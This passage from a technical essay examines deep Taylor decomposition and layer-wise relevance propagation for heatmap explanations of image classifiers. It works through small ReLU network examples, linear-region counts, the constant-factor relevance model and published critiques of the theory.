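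With gradient×input, the relevance falls steadily to 1 as t approaches 1, then drops to zero when u switches off. It does not approach a root gradually, and the expansion misses the height of the jump.

The shares in the w² rule depend only on the weights, so the rule gives a straight line, which the expansion recovers in full. This does not justify using the rule everywhere, because applying it at every layer of a network of weighted layers without pooling would give each neuron a fixed fraction of the output, and every image would have the same heatmap up to a change of scale. The z⁺ function is hard to expand because its shares depend on the image, which makes the function curved.

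This affects what Montavon and colleagues can mean by "true relevance", a phrase they use in an experiment where they train a small network to predict the relevance of neurons in a lower layer. They compute the targets by applying the z⁺ rule to the top layer. A close fit to those targets would show that the network imitates z⁺ well, but not that 1.5 is the correct relevance for h₁ rather than 1 or 3.

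### Searching for one root of the whole network

The intermediate relevances cause the problem, so one could skip them and expand the entire network around a single root. The nearest root is the permitted image ξ that minimises ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0.

This works well in the example network. The nearest root to (2, 1, 1) is about (1.33, 0.67, 1.33), and the expansion gives the heatmap (1.33, 0.33, 0.33), which is positive and sums to 2. The shortest path to this root runs along the gradient, (2, 1, −1), so the relevances are proportional to the squared derivatives, 4, 1 and 1. The heatmap is therefore the sensitivity map rescaled to sum to the output.

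The search is easy here because both upper weights are positive. The images with zero output therefore form a convex set, so any point between two roots is also a root. Changing one weight can make the set non-convex. If u were max(0, h₁ − h₂), both (0, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2) would be roots, but their midpoint (1, 1, 2) would not, because h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0 there, which gives an output of 1. When the root set is not convex, a search that improves its answer in small steps can settle on a root far from the nearest one. Trained networks have negative weights throughout, and Montavon and colleagues warn that the problem is not necessarily solvable.

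Even when the search finds a root, that root can be uninformative. Adversarial examples are images with small, often invisible changes that alter a classifier's output, and people construct them by solving much the same minimisation problem. Montavon and colleagues cite an early paper on adversarial examples for their root search. In their example of the blurred-out building, faint noise might be enough to bring the score to zero. The nearest root would then be the original photograph plus that noise, with the building still visible. As Sixt and Landgraf point out, the difference x − x̃ is then tiny and uninterpretable.

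Montavon and colleagues tried the single-root method on a deeper version of their MNIST detector. The first layer had 400 detection neurons, which the network summed in groups of four, and a second layer of 400 produced the output. The heatmaps were noisy and incomplete. They were positive but lost relevance, as in the one-layer network. The researchers did not attempt the root search on two large ImageNet classifiers, because it would have taken too much computation.

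### The exact formula inside a linear region

A ReLU network does have an exact local formula that requires no search. Once it is known which neurons are active, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For the image (2, 1, 1), all three neurons are active and

f(x) = (2x₁ − x₂) + (2x₂ − x₃) − 2 = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2

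The gradient×input terms are 4, 1 and −1. Together with the bias of −2, they add up to exactly the output of 2.

The formula holds only within the image's linear region. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) defines these regions by activation patterns, which record whether each neuron's weighted sum is positive or negative. Each pattern that some input produces corresponds to one convex region. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, but some may be impossible. In the example network, u cannot be active when h₁ and h₂ are both off, so there are seven regions instead of eight.

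For one convolutional layer, Xiong and colleagues derive the exact maximum. With d kernels, assign to each kernel position p a whole number tₚ between 0 and d. For any group of positions, the numbers must not add up to more than the count of input values that the group covers. The maximum is then

Σ Πₚ C(d, tₚ)

where the sum runs over all permitted assignments and C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t kernels out of d. Randomly drawn weights and biases also produce this many regions on average.

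In the three-pixel layer, each position covers two pixels and the two positions together cover three, so the conditions are t₁ ≤ 2, t₂ ≤ 2 and t₁ + t₂ ≤ 3. The layer has 4 regions with one kernel and 1,111 with ten. A dense layer with the same 20 neurons could reach 1,351. The convolutional layer has fewer because the neurons at its first position don't depend on the third pixel, so their boundary planes are all parallel to that pixel's axis and can't cross as freely as planes with unrestricted weights. But it produces more regions per parameter, since it has only 30 parameters and the dense layer has 80.

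Xiong and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the number of linear regions in networks with several convolutional layers. They conclude that, under mild assumptions about the architecture, deep convolutional networks have exponentially more regions per parameter than shallow ones. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) had already argued this for networks with piecewise linear units and described how it would apply to convolutional ones. Each layer maps many different pieces of its input space onto the same outputs, so every cut a higher layer makes reappears in all of those pieces.

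These counts cover the whole input space, so they don't measure the region around a particular photograph, and the counts for deep networks are worst-case bounds. Still, the regions are probably small. In the example network, the image is about 0.45 away from the boundary where h₂ switches off, closer than the nearest root at 0.82. A convolutional layer that produces 64 feature maps from a 224 × 224 image, with padding at the border, has 3.2 million neurons, and each contributes a boundary. Sixt and Landgraf regard the regions' small size as the more general problem behind the usual arguments against expanding the whole network.

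The old formula is unreliable across a boundary. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) makes the same point about training. An approximation built from the gradient holds the set of active neurons fixed, so it contains no information about slopes on the other side of the boundary. Gradient×input still multiplies each slope by the pixel's full distance from black. For the black image, the example formula gives −2, but the network outputs 0.

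### Noisy gradients and sudden jumps

The small size of the regions matters more when neighbouring regions have different slopes. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that these slopes can be almost unrelated in deep networks without skip connections. They first studied networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per layer, computing the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative varied like Brownian motion, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

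Their explanation is based on counting paths, since the gradient is a sum over all paths through active neurons from a given neuron to the output. They assume that each of two inputs activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. Each additional layer then halves the fraction of one input's paths that the other shares. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Residual networks, where skip connections carry each layer's input past it, keep much more of the correlation. For 100 such layers with batch normalisation, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if the network scales each layer's contribution by 0.1, and a correlation of 0.1 without this scaling.

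This theory covers fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues saw similar shattering in convolutional networks on real data, but they expect it to decrease during training and leave open how it affects training. The white-noise result is therefore weak evidence about a trained classifier.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) provides more direct evidence from VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier without skip connections. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the input changed the gradient×input heatmap by 1.5% and those of the other propagation rules by 0.06% to 0.11%. A change of 1.5% would be hard to notice on a screen, but it is at least 13 times as large as the others. Montavon, Samek and Müller had earlier moved a handwritten 2 across the input of a trained convolutional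 network and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's score varied little, but the explanations from sensitivity analysis and gradient×input fluctuated strongly.

The reason is visible in one of their smaller examples, the function max(x₁, x₂) built from two layers of ReLUs. The points (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are nearly identical, and the output is 1.01 at both. Yet gradient×input assigns 1.01 to the first input and nothing to the second at (1.01, 1), and the reverse at (1, 1.01). Propagating with z⁺ through the same network gives (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51).

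Max-pooling adds more switches of this kind, because each pooling window has boundaries where a different neuron becomes the largest. The region counts of Xiong and colleagues leave pooling out. Suppose the three-pixel network ends in max-pooling over h₁ and h₂ instead of the neuron u. At the image (2, 2, 2), both activations are 2. If the first pixel is slightly brighter, h₁ is larger and gradient×input gives approximately (4, −2, 0). If the first pixel is slightly darker, h₂ is larger and gradient×input gives (0, 4, −2). The score barely changes, but the positive relevance moves from the first pixel to the second.

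Even with z⁺ for the convolution, the heatmap still jumps from about (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) if the pooling layer passes all the relevance to the winner. Gibaru and Nyiri note that z⁺ stays continuous across an isolated ReLU kink, but that every rule they consider may jump when the winner of a max-pooling window changes. Montavon, Samek and Müller avoid the jump by dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations in the window, which gives (1, 1, 0) on both sides of the change. However, h₁ and h₂ then receive equal relevance even though only one of them determines the output.

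Gradient×input is still correct as a description of the formula that the network applies to this exact image. If a tiny change to the image switches the formula, an accurate description has to change too. People who reject gradient×input usually want a broader explanation, such as why the network recognises a cat in this and similar photographs. That is reasonable to want, but gradient×input is exact only for the local formula.

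### Layer-by-layer expansion stays within the same regions

Deep Taylor decomposition is supposed to avoid these problems by expanding each neuron's relevance separately. Sixt and Landgraf examined what happens when this is done literally, with no relevance model. Expanding a lower neuron's relevance requires evaluating the relevance function above it at the root point. That function's own roots depend on its input, so they must be found again for the new point. With a separate root for every neuron, the number of root searches multiplies by the width of a layer at each step.

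They also prove that the recursion doesn't enlarge the area in which a root may lie. At any layer, a valid root must be in the same linear region of the entire remaining network, from that layer to the output, as the actual activations. Breaking the problem into layers therefore doesn't allow an exact first-order expansion to reach a distant reference image.

Sixt and Landgraf show that if the roots stay fixed while the input varies within its region, the recursion reduces to the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root, plus the relevance at the root. If the root is zero and has no relevance, this is gradient×input again.

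In the example network, the z⁺ rule puts the root for u at (1.5, 0.5), obtained by scaling the activations (3, 1) down proportionally until they sum to 2. This root moves when the first pixel changes, which makes the relevance of h₁ equal to t(t − 1)/(t + 1). If the root stayed fixed, the relevance of h₁ would be h₁ − 1.5, which has the same slopes as h₁, so expanding it would pass the ordinary gradient down to the pixels.

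If the roots instead move with the input, the slope of a relevance function also includes the slope of the root's movement. The theory barely restricts this movement, so one can choose it to produce any slope and therefore any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify every explanation is insufficient. A rule such as z⁺ does fix how the root moves, so anyone who applies it to the same network gets the same heatmap. The objection is that the Taylor expansion does not justify preferring that heatmap to others.

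### Smooth activation functions

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), removes the kinks that cause much of the trouble but creates other problems. A Taylor expansion can then start from any point, but because the network has no linear regions, first-order terms are no longer exact anywhere, and a root far from the image might require an unreasonable number of higher-order terms. Softplus is also positive everywhere, so if the output neuron uses it, the network has no exact root, only points where the output is small.

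The recursion makes matters worse, as Sixt and Landgraf show. The relevance of one layer already contains a derivative of the relevance above it:

R = R′(ã) · (a − ã)

Here R on the left is the relevance of the lower layer, R′ is the slope of the upper relevance and ã is the root. Passing this relevance down another layer requires differentiating the product, which has the slope R′(ã) as a factor. This produces a second derivative of the upper relevance, multiplied by a − ã. In a ReLU network that term is zero, because the slope is constant within a linear region. With softplus the term remains, and the next layer down adds a third derivative, so a network with n layers has derivatives of order n.

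Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. Making the softplus resemble a ReLU more closely does not eliminate them. The sharper version log(1 + e^(βt))/β approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its second derivative at t = 0 is β/4, so this term also grows near the kink.

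## Approximating the unknown relevance function without training

Montavon and colleagues define a relevance model as a function that takes a layer's activations and returns the relevance of a neuron above them, in a form that lets that relevance be redistributed onto the activations. The model therefore has to approximate the relevance function and be easy to decompose. In a deep network, the exact relevance function is hard to decompose. A weighted sum is easy to decompose but may approximate it poorly.

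A Taylor decomposition compares an image with a root point, so the relevance model needs to be accurate both at the image and between the two.

Montavon and colleagues propose two relevance models, both based on the structure of the one-layer network, for which they already have rules. One is a small network trained to predict relevance. The other reuses the original network's weights and needs no training. They argue that the second is practical because a large network may have taken weeks or months to train, and people should be able to explain it without training another model for each of its neurons.

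### Relevance as activation times a constant

The training-free model starts from the exact relevance of a pooled neuron, which is a product of three factors:

Rₖ = (Σⱼ hⱼ) · (pooling ratio) · (top-down term)

Montavon and colleagues argue that the pooling ratio and the top-down term depend only weakly on the activations hⱼ, and they treat both as constants. Writing C for their product, the relevance model is

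R̂ₖ = C · Σⱼ hⱼ

where C is positive and takes whatever value makes the model correct for the current image.

The first step divides this relevance among the detection neurons in the pool. As in the one-layer network, the only admissible root is the origin. The slope is now C instead of 1, so

Rⱼ = C · hⱼ = ( hⱼ / Σⱼ′ hⱼ′ ) · Rₖ

The second step divides the relevance of each detection neuron among its inputs. Substituting the formula for hⱼ gives

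Rⱼ = C · max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

Multiplying a ReLU by a positive constant makes it steeper but doesn't change where it reaches zero. The roots are therefore the same as in the one-layer network, and so are the distances to them. Only the slopes change, from wᵢⱼ to C·wᵢⱼ. For a search direction v, the relevance of input i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ C·hⱼ · ( vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ ) = Σⱼ ( vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ ) · Rⱼ

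The constant has disappeared into Rⱼ, so nobody has to calculate it separately. The result is the general propagation rule from the one-layer network.

To continue to the next layer down, the relevance of each input must again be an activation times something that one can treat as constant. The z⁺ rule has this form, because xᵢ factors out of the sum:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ ( wᵢⱼ⁺Rⱼ / Σᵢ′ xᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ⁺ )

The w² rule can assign positive relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero, so that relevance cannot be written as the activation times a constant. The zᴮ rule has the same problem. Montavon and colleagues therefore use z⁺ in every layer except the first, where the backward pass ends and they can use w² or zᴮ to suit the pixels. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

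### The constant in the two-layer example

In the two-layer example network, neurons h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 feed the output u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2) = 2. The top-down term is 0.5 for both neurons, so the training-free model replaces their relevance functions with 0.5·h₁ and 0.5·h₂, which match the exact relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 at this image. Applying z⁺ to the first layer assigns the full 1.5 to the first pixel and the full 0.5 to the second, so the heatmap is (1.5, 0.5, 0). With zᴮ and pixel bounds of 0 and 2, the heatmap is about (1.2, 0.63, 0.17).

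Each heatmap is exactly half of its one-layer counterpart because both neurons have the same constant. In larger networks, the constants differ between neurons. The upper layers affect how relevance reaches the pixels only through these constants, since the formulas for the lower layers contain only local weights and activations.

Both heatmaps sum to the output of 2. Expanding the exact relevance functions along the z⁺ search directions recovered at most 1.43 of that output, so the approximation conserves more relevance than the exact functions do. The table compares the exact and approximate relevance functions for h₁ as the first pixel changes and the others stay at 1.

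| First pixel | h₁ | Exact relevance of h₁ | Training-free model, 0.5·h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 (actual image) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (z⁺ root) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is a straight line through zero and the actual relevance. A first-order expansion of a straight line has no remainder, so it recovers all 1.5 units even if the line fits the relevance function poorly between those two points. Conservation therefore follows from the assumption that relevance is linear in the activation, and does not show that the assumption is accurate.

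The model fits poorly in this case. Between pixel values of 1 and 0.5, where u is off, the true top-down term is 0, but the model keeps it at 0.5. Even at the actual image, where the values agree, the model's slope is 0.5 instead of 0.875.

A poor fit can also assign relevance to the wrong pixel. For example, a network might have two non-negative pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₂, with output max(0, p − q). This output always equals x₁, so the second pixel has no effect. The z⁺ rule assigns all of the relevance to p because only p has a positive weight in the upper layer. The exact relevance function of p is therefore x₁, and expanding it would assign all of the relevance to the first pixel.

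The top-down term for p is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.5 if both pixels are 1. The training-free model treats this term as constant and uses 0.5·(x₁ + x₂), so each pixel receives 0.5. In the actual network, brightening the second pixel raises p and lowers the top-down term by the same factor, so their product does not change. The model omits the decrease in the top-down term and therefore assigns relevance to a pixel that has no effect. Sarpong and Commey list this as a property of LRP, where some rules can give relevance to an input that never affects the output.

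### The argument that the factor barely changes

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller restate the model without the pooling ratio. They begin by assuming that Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where aₖ is the neuron's activation and cₖ is positive and constant. Moving the constant inside the ReLU gives what they call a relevance neuron:

Rₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼw′ⱼₖ + b′ₖ), with w′ⱼₖ = wⱼₖcₖ and b′ₖ = bₖcₖ

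This is an ordinary ReLU neuron with rescaled weights, and they again require its bias to be zero or negative. They apply z⁺ to it and show that the relevance in the layer below is also a product, aⱼcⱼ. If cⱼ is positive and roughly constant, they can build another relevance neuron and repeat the process. This makes the argument's structure clearer than in 2015. At the output, relevance equals activation, so the constant is exactly 1. The argument then moves down through the layers, and whether each layer's factors are roughly constant depends on whether the factors above them are.

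They call cⱼ approximately constant because its dependence on aⱼ is "very indirect (diluted by two nested sums)" and the other quantities in its formula are constant or approximately constant.

cⱼ is exactly constant if the upper neurons have no negative weights and no biases. Each term in its formula contains the ratio of an upper neuron's activation to the sum of the positive contributions it receives. Without negative weights and biases, every ratio is 1, so cⱼ depends only on the weights. In the example network, removing the bias of −2 would make both top-down terms 1 for every image that activates h₁ or h₂. The changes in cⱼ therefore come from negative weights and biases, which z⁺ leaves out of its shares.

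The dilution argument is reasonable when one activation changes, but much weaker when many change together. Suppose 100 neurons with activations of 1 feed an upper neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −50. The upper activation is 50, and each top-down term is 0.5. If one of the 100 neurons switches off, the term becomes 49/99, or about 0.495. But finding a root for a neuron means changing its inputs, and neighbouring neurons in a convolutional layer share many of those inputs. If the search switches off 50 neurons, the upper activation and the top-down term both fall to zero.

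### More rules from the same model

The 2015 and 2018 derivations justify z⁺ for the hidden layers. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, again present deep Taylor decomposition as the theoretical justification for LRP, this time with a wider set of rules. All of these rules have the general form and differ in how they measure a contribution:

- LRP-0 uses the activation times the weight, aⱼwⱼₖ.
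- LRP-ε uses the same contributions but adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator.
- LRP-γ replaces the weight wⱼₖ with wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺, so that positive contributions count for more.

Each formula contains the activation aⱼ as a factor, so relevance in the layer below is again an activation times another term. Under these rules that term can be negative, so it cannot be moved inside the ReLU as in the 2018 step. The decomposition still works if the term stays outside.

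The rules correspond to different expansion points for the same relevance model. For LRP-0, the point is the origin. For LRP-γ, it is found by moving from the actual activations toward zero, reducing the positively weighted inputs 1 + γ times as fast as the others, until the neuron switches off. For LRP-ε, it follows from the rule's formula and is the actual input multiplied by ε/(z + ε), where z is the weighted sum, here without a bias. The table shows how each choice divides the 1.5 units that h₁ holds in the example network.

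| Rule for h₁ | Expansion point (pixels 1 and 2) | h₁ at that point | Relevance of pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −0.5) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 | (1.5, −0.38) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.29, 0.57) | 0 | (1.71, −0.21) |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 1) | 0 | (1.5, 0) |

As γ increases from zero, the root moves along the neuron's boundary from the LRP-0 point toward the z⁺ point, and the negative relevance shrinks. LRP-γ therefore interpolates between two rules that the earlier derivation already allowed.

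The neuron still has an activation of 0.75 at the LRP-ε point, so the point isn't a root. As a result, 0.375 units of relevance are not passed on, and the pixels receive only 1.125. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explicitly writes this remainder as the zero-order term of the expansion and describes the choice of root as a way to keep it small. The loss is negligible with the tiny ε that programmers use to avoid dividing by zero, while a larger ε removes relevance on purpose.

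Sixt and Landgraf point out that some LRP-γ roots fall outside the range of a ReLU's outputs. At γ = 0 this happens when a positive bias makes the activation larger than the weighted sum. If h₁ had a bias of +2, its activation would be 5 and its weighted sum 3, and the search toward the origin would overshoot to about (−1.33, −0.67). A preceding ReLU layer could never produce those negative values, which would have disqualified the root in 2015.

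The wider set also leaves the user with more choices. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), which applies LRP to networks that decode errors in quantum computers, treats γ and ε as free hyperparameters to set or optimise. The relevance model offers no way to choose their values, because it is equally linear at all of these points.

### Whether the roots stay in the right region

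Sixt and Landgraf reject a global constant, since a different input can produce a completely different output and so a different amount of relevance. They accept that a local constant could be correct if the root stays in the linear region of the input, where the network's gradient doesn't change.

Under z⁺, the top-down term can change even within a linear region. In the example network, all three neurons are active for every value of the first pixel above 1, so the image stays in one linear region. Yet the top-down term of h₁ rises from 0 to 0.5 as the pixel goes from 1 to 2, and it keeps rising beyond that. This is possible because the term is a ratio of activations, whereas for gradient×input it is the gradient itself, which is constant within a region.

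The training-free model also has no step that checks where its roots lie. The search for a root stops when the neuron being decomposed reaches zero, no matter how many other neurons have switched on or off along the way. Sixt and Landgraf ran a small experiment to test whether the rules still keep the roots in the input's linear region, as their proof requires.

Their untrained network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, with random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs that produced an output above 0.1 and explicitly calculated the root points for LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z⁺, which ordinary LRP code never does. As a check, they compared the resulting relevances with those from Captum, a widely used software library, and found differences below 10⁻⁸.

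Proving that two points share a linear region requires a path between them along which the gradient never changes. Sixt and Landgraf tested only whether the gradients at the two points were equal, which is necessary but not sufficient. None of the four rules produced roots that all passed this test. With γ = 1, 38.70% of roots passed, so at least 61.30% were in a different linear region.

They also found that, for γ = 1, 13.85% of the roots gave the same network output as the original input. Such a root is an odd reference point for an explanation, because the difference between it and the input did not change the score.

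This refutes the claim that the rules always choose valid roots, and Sixt and Landgraf say they wanted only one counterexample. It is weak evidence of how often the rules fail in a trained convolutional network, because the inputs were random and the layers were dense. Each root also lies on the boundary where its own neuron switches off, so whether it passes can depend on which side's derivative the code uses. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

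A failed test means only that the first-order Taylor expansion of the actual network doesn't justify the heatmap, not that the heatmap is wrong. The expansion is still exact for the relevance model, so the heatmap's validity depends on whether that model is a good substitute for the unknown relevance function.

### What the constant rules out

The exact recursion avoids the constant but depends on the choice of roots. Fixed roots reduce it to a form of gradient×input, and roots that vary with the input can be used to justify any heatmap, as Sixt and Landgraf showed.

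The example network shows how much freedom moving roots give. For the actual activations (3, 1), z⁺ places the root of u at (1.5, 0.5). Suppose someone defines the root as (h₂ + 0.5, 1.5 − h₂) instead. At the actual activations this is the same point, so h₁ and h₂ still receive 1.5 and 0.5. The coordinates also always add up to 2, so u is always zero there. But the relevance of h₁ is now

R₁ = h₁ − (h₂ + 0.5) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5

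which depends on the third pixel, even though that pixel is outside the receptive field of h₁. The image (1.5, 1, 0.5) is a root of this function. All three neurons are active there, as they are for the original image, and the root of u is (2, 0), which is admissible. Expanding at this image gives 1 unit to the first pixel and 0.5 to the third. The relevance of h₂ becomes 2h₂ − 1.5, and darkening the second pixel slightly assigns all 0.5 units to that pixel. The heatmap is (1, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (1.5, 0.5, 0).

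This heatmap satisfies every condition of the recursive method. It is positive, it sums to the output, and its pixel roots lie in the correct linear region. But few people would accept it, because part of the relevance of h₁ goes to a pixel outside the receptive field of h₁.

The training-free model excludes such cases because it holds the top-down term constant. The relevance of h₁ then depends only on h₁, so it can flow only to pixels in the receptive field. This restriction comes from the constant-factor assumption, not from Taylor's theorem.

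Sixt and Landgraf similarly criticize the recursion, which Montavon and colleagues motivate by analogy with divide-and-conquer algorithms, which solve a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, have a stronger basis because they are the only division that satisfies four stated axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

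The theory matters because people have cited it as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, which lists LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among the reasons to consider it trustworthy and robust. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the overview, had helped develop LRP. Sixt and Landgraf urge caution with such claims and see no way to repair the theory. An alternative justification based on entropy avoids the relevance function, but it relies on different assumptions that also need defending.

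### Results on images

Montavon and colleagues tested the training-free model on their two-layer MNIST detector, using the zᴮ rule for the pixels. The heatmaps covered the target digits and resembled those from the one-layer network. They conserved relevance fully, which follows from the algebra. They also looked about as good as the heatmaps from the trained relevance model, so the extra training brought no visible benefit on this task.

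Their larger test used CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, without changing either network. Some biases in these networks were positive, which the theory doesn't allow, so the researchers treated each positive bias as an extra input neuron that could receive relevance. If h₁ in the three-pixel network has a bias of +2, for example, its positive contributions are 4 from the first pixel and 2 from the bias. The first pixel then receives two-thirds of h₁'s relevance, and the relevance of the pixels no longer adds up to the full output. The researchers also skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass.

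On photographs from two public image collections, the heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and the wheels of a motorbike. They also marked both frogs in a picture of two and gave little relevance to the grass behind the motorbike. Sensitivity analysis instead put most of its relevance on a few pixels. The method did less well with sheep against a background of the same colour and with a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background. Montavon and colleagues suggest that the scene was difficult for the network as well as for the heatmapping.

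These results suggest that the approximation is useful, but they don't distinguish its errors from the network's. If relevance falls on the background, the network may have relied on the background, or the constant may have been a bad approximation for that image. A heatmap that covers the object is also ambiguous, since a network can classify an image correctly from the object's surroundings. Montavon and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and did not measure how much the top-down terms changed between each image and its roots. That measurement would test the assumption directly, and it requires only extra forward and backward passes at the root points.

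Later users have tended to defend LRP by its practical properties. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to track which objects game-playing agents rely on during training. They chose it because it preserves total relevance, produces sharper maps than gradient methods and requires less computation than repeatedly altering the input. Preserving total relevance is a weak reason, because conservation holds even when the constant is badly wrong. But they also repeated their main results with two gradient methods and a perturbation method, none of which needs a relevance model. Where the methods agree, the finding is unlikely to result from the constant-factor assumption.

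## Learning the relevance function or the signal direction from data

The training-free model assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant. Researchers can instead compute the neuron's exact relevance for many images and train a small network to predict it from the activations in the layer below. A second approach keeps the constant but learns the search direction, which determines how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs.

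### The min-max relevance model

Montavon and colleagues give their trained model the structure of the one-layer network, so that they can reuse its rules. For a neuron k and the activations xᵢ below it, the model is

rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢmᵢⱼ + gⱼ)

R̂ₖ = Σⱼ rⱼ

The units rⱼ are new detection neurons with their own weights mᵢⱼ, and they add up to the predicted relevance R̂ₖ. Their bias gⱼ changes from image to image because it depends on the relevances Rₗ in the layer above:

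gⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗnₗⱼ + eⱼ)

Training adjusts mᵢⱼ, nₗⱼ and eⱼ to minimise the mean squared error ⟨(R̂ₖ − Rₖ)²⟩ over the training images. The targets Rₖ come from applying the z⁺ rule to the layers above.

The minimum in the second formula keeps the bias at or below zero, as the one-layer rules require, so the upper layers can only reduce a unit's output. Montavon and colleagues describe the bias as an inhibitor that keeps a unit off when its feature is present in the image but matches nothing relevant in the upper layers. High relevance in the upper layers cannot create relevance in an empty patch of the image, because a unit with no input stays at zero.

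In the backward pass, each unit receives its own output rⱼ as relevance. The w², z⁺ or zᴮ rule divides this among the inputs, using the relevance model's weights mᵢⱼ instead of the network's own. The inputs therefore receive the predicted relevance R̂ₖ in total, not the true relevance Rₖ. If the true relevance is 1.5 and the model predicts 1.4, the total is 0.1 too low. Montavon and colleagues call the result approximately conservative, with an error that depends on how far the predictions are from the targets on average. Rescaling the units' outputs to sum to Rₖ would only hide the error.

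### Fitting one unit in the example network

In the two-layer example network, where u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2) and h₂ = 1, the exact relevance of h₁ is h₁(h₁ − 1)/(h₁ + 1) when h₁ > 1. The simplest trained model is a single unit with a constant bias. Fitting it by least squares to the exact relevance at the six values of h₁ in the table gives max(0, 0.89h₁ − 1.14).

| h₁ | Exact relevance | Constant-factor model, 0.5·h₁ | Fitted unit |
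|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 (actual image) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 3.31 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.45 for the constant-factor model and 0.02 for the fitted unit. The fitted unit's output falls to zero at h₁ = 1.28, close to the true value of 1, whereas the constant-factor model's output stays positive until h₁ reaches zero.

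This comparison slightly favors the fitted unit, because the constant-factor model uses a new constant for each image and is always exact at that image. The fitted unit uses the same parameters for all images, so it follows the whole curve but is 0.03 too high at the actual image.

The better fit barely changes the heatmap here. Since h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, the fitted unit in terms of the pixels is max(0, 1.78x₁ − 0.89x₂ − 1.14). Its weights are a multiple of the original kernel, so every rule divides the unit's relevance in the same proportions as before. The first pixel's relevance under z⁺ is 1.53 instead of 1.5.

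Training can change how relevance is divided among the inputs if the learned weights differ from the kernel. In the network with p = x₁ + x₂, q = x₂ and output max(0, p − q), the training-free model assigned half of the relevance to the second pixel, which has no effect on the output. Because the exact relevance of p is x₁, a trained unit can reach zero error with the weights (1, 0), which assign no relevance to the second pixel.

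It learns this only if the two pixels differ in the training images. If they are always equal, the weights (0.5, 0.5) also have zero error and reproduce the mistake. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so many sets of weights may fit almost equally well. Montavon and colleagues note that training the model is generally a non-convex problem without a unique solution, so two training runs could produce different heatmaps for the same network.

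The fit also depends on the range of the activations. Fitting the single unit to h₁ = 10, 15 and 20 gives max(0, 0.991h₁ − 1.736). At h₁ = 3 this function predicts 1.24, which loses about a sixth of the relevance.

The fit also breaks down when h₂ changes. If h₂ is 3 instead of 1, the exact relevance of h₁ = 3 is 2, but the fitted unit still gives 1.53. A bias that depends on the upper relevance can correct this. The relevance of u is u itself, so consider the following unit, with numbers chosen by hand:

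r = max(0, h₁ + min(0, 0.25u − 2))

The unit gives the exact value when h₂ = 1 (u is 2 and the output is 1.5) and when h₂ = 3 (u is 4 and the output is 2). If u is off, then h₁ is at most 2, so the bias of −2 switches the unit off as well. When h₂ = 9, u is 10 and the minimum sets the bias to zero, so the unit gives 3 instead of the exact value, 2.5.

The trained model still assumes a constant bias. The one-layer rules hold the bias fixed during the root search, but it depends on u, which changes with the pixels. In the hand-set unit with h₂ = 1, the root is at h₁ = 1.5 if the bias stays at its current value and at 1.8 if it moves with u. Montavon and colleagues argue that the bias depends only weakly on the lower activations. They justify the constant in the training-free model in much the same way, so the trained model makes a smaller assumption of the same kind.

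### The two-layer test on handwritten digits

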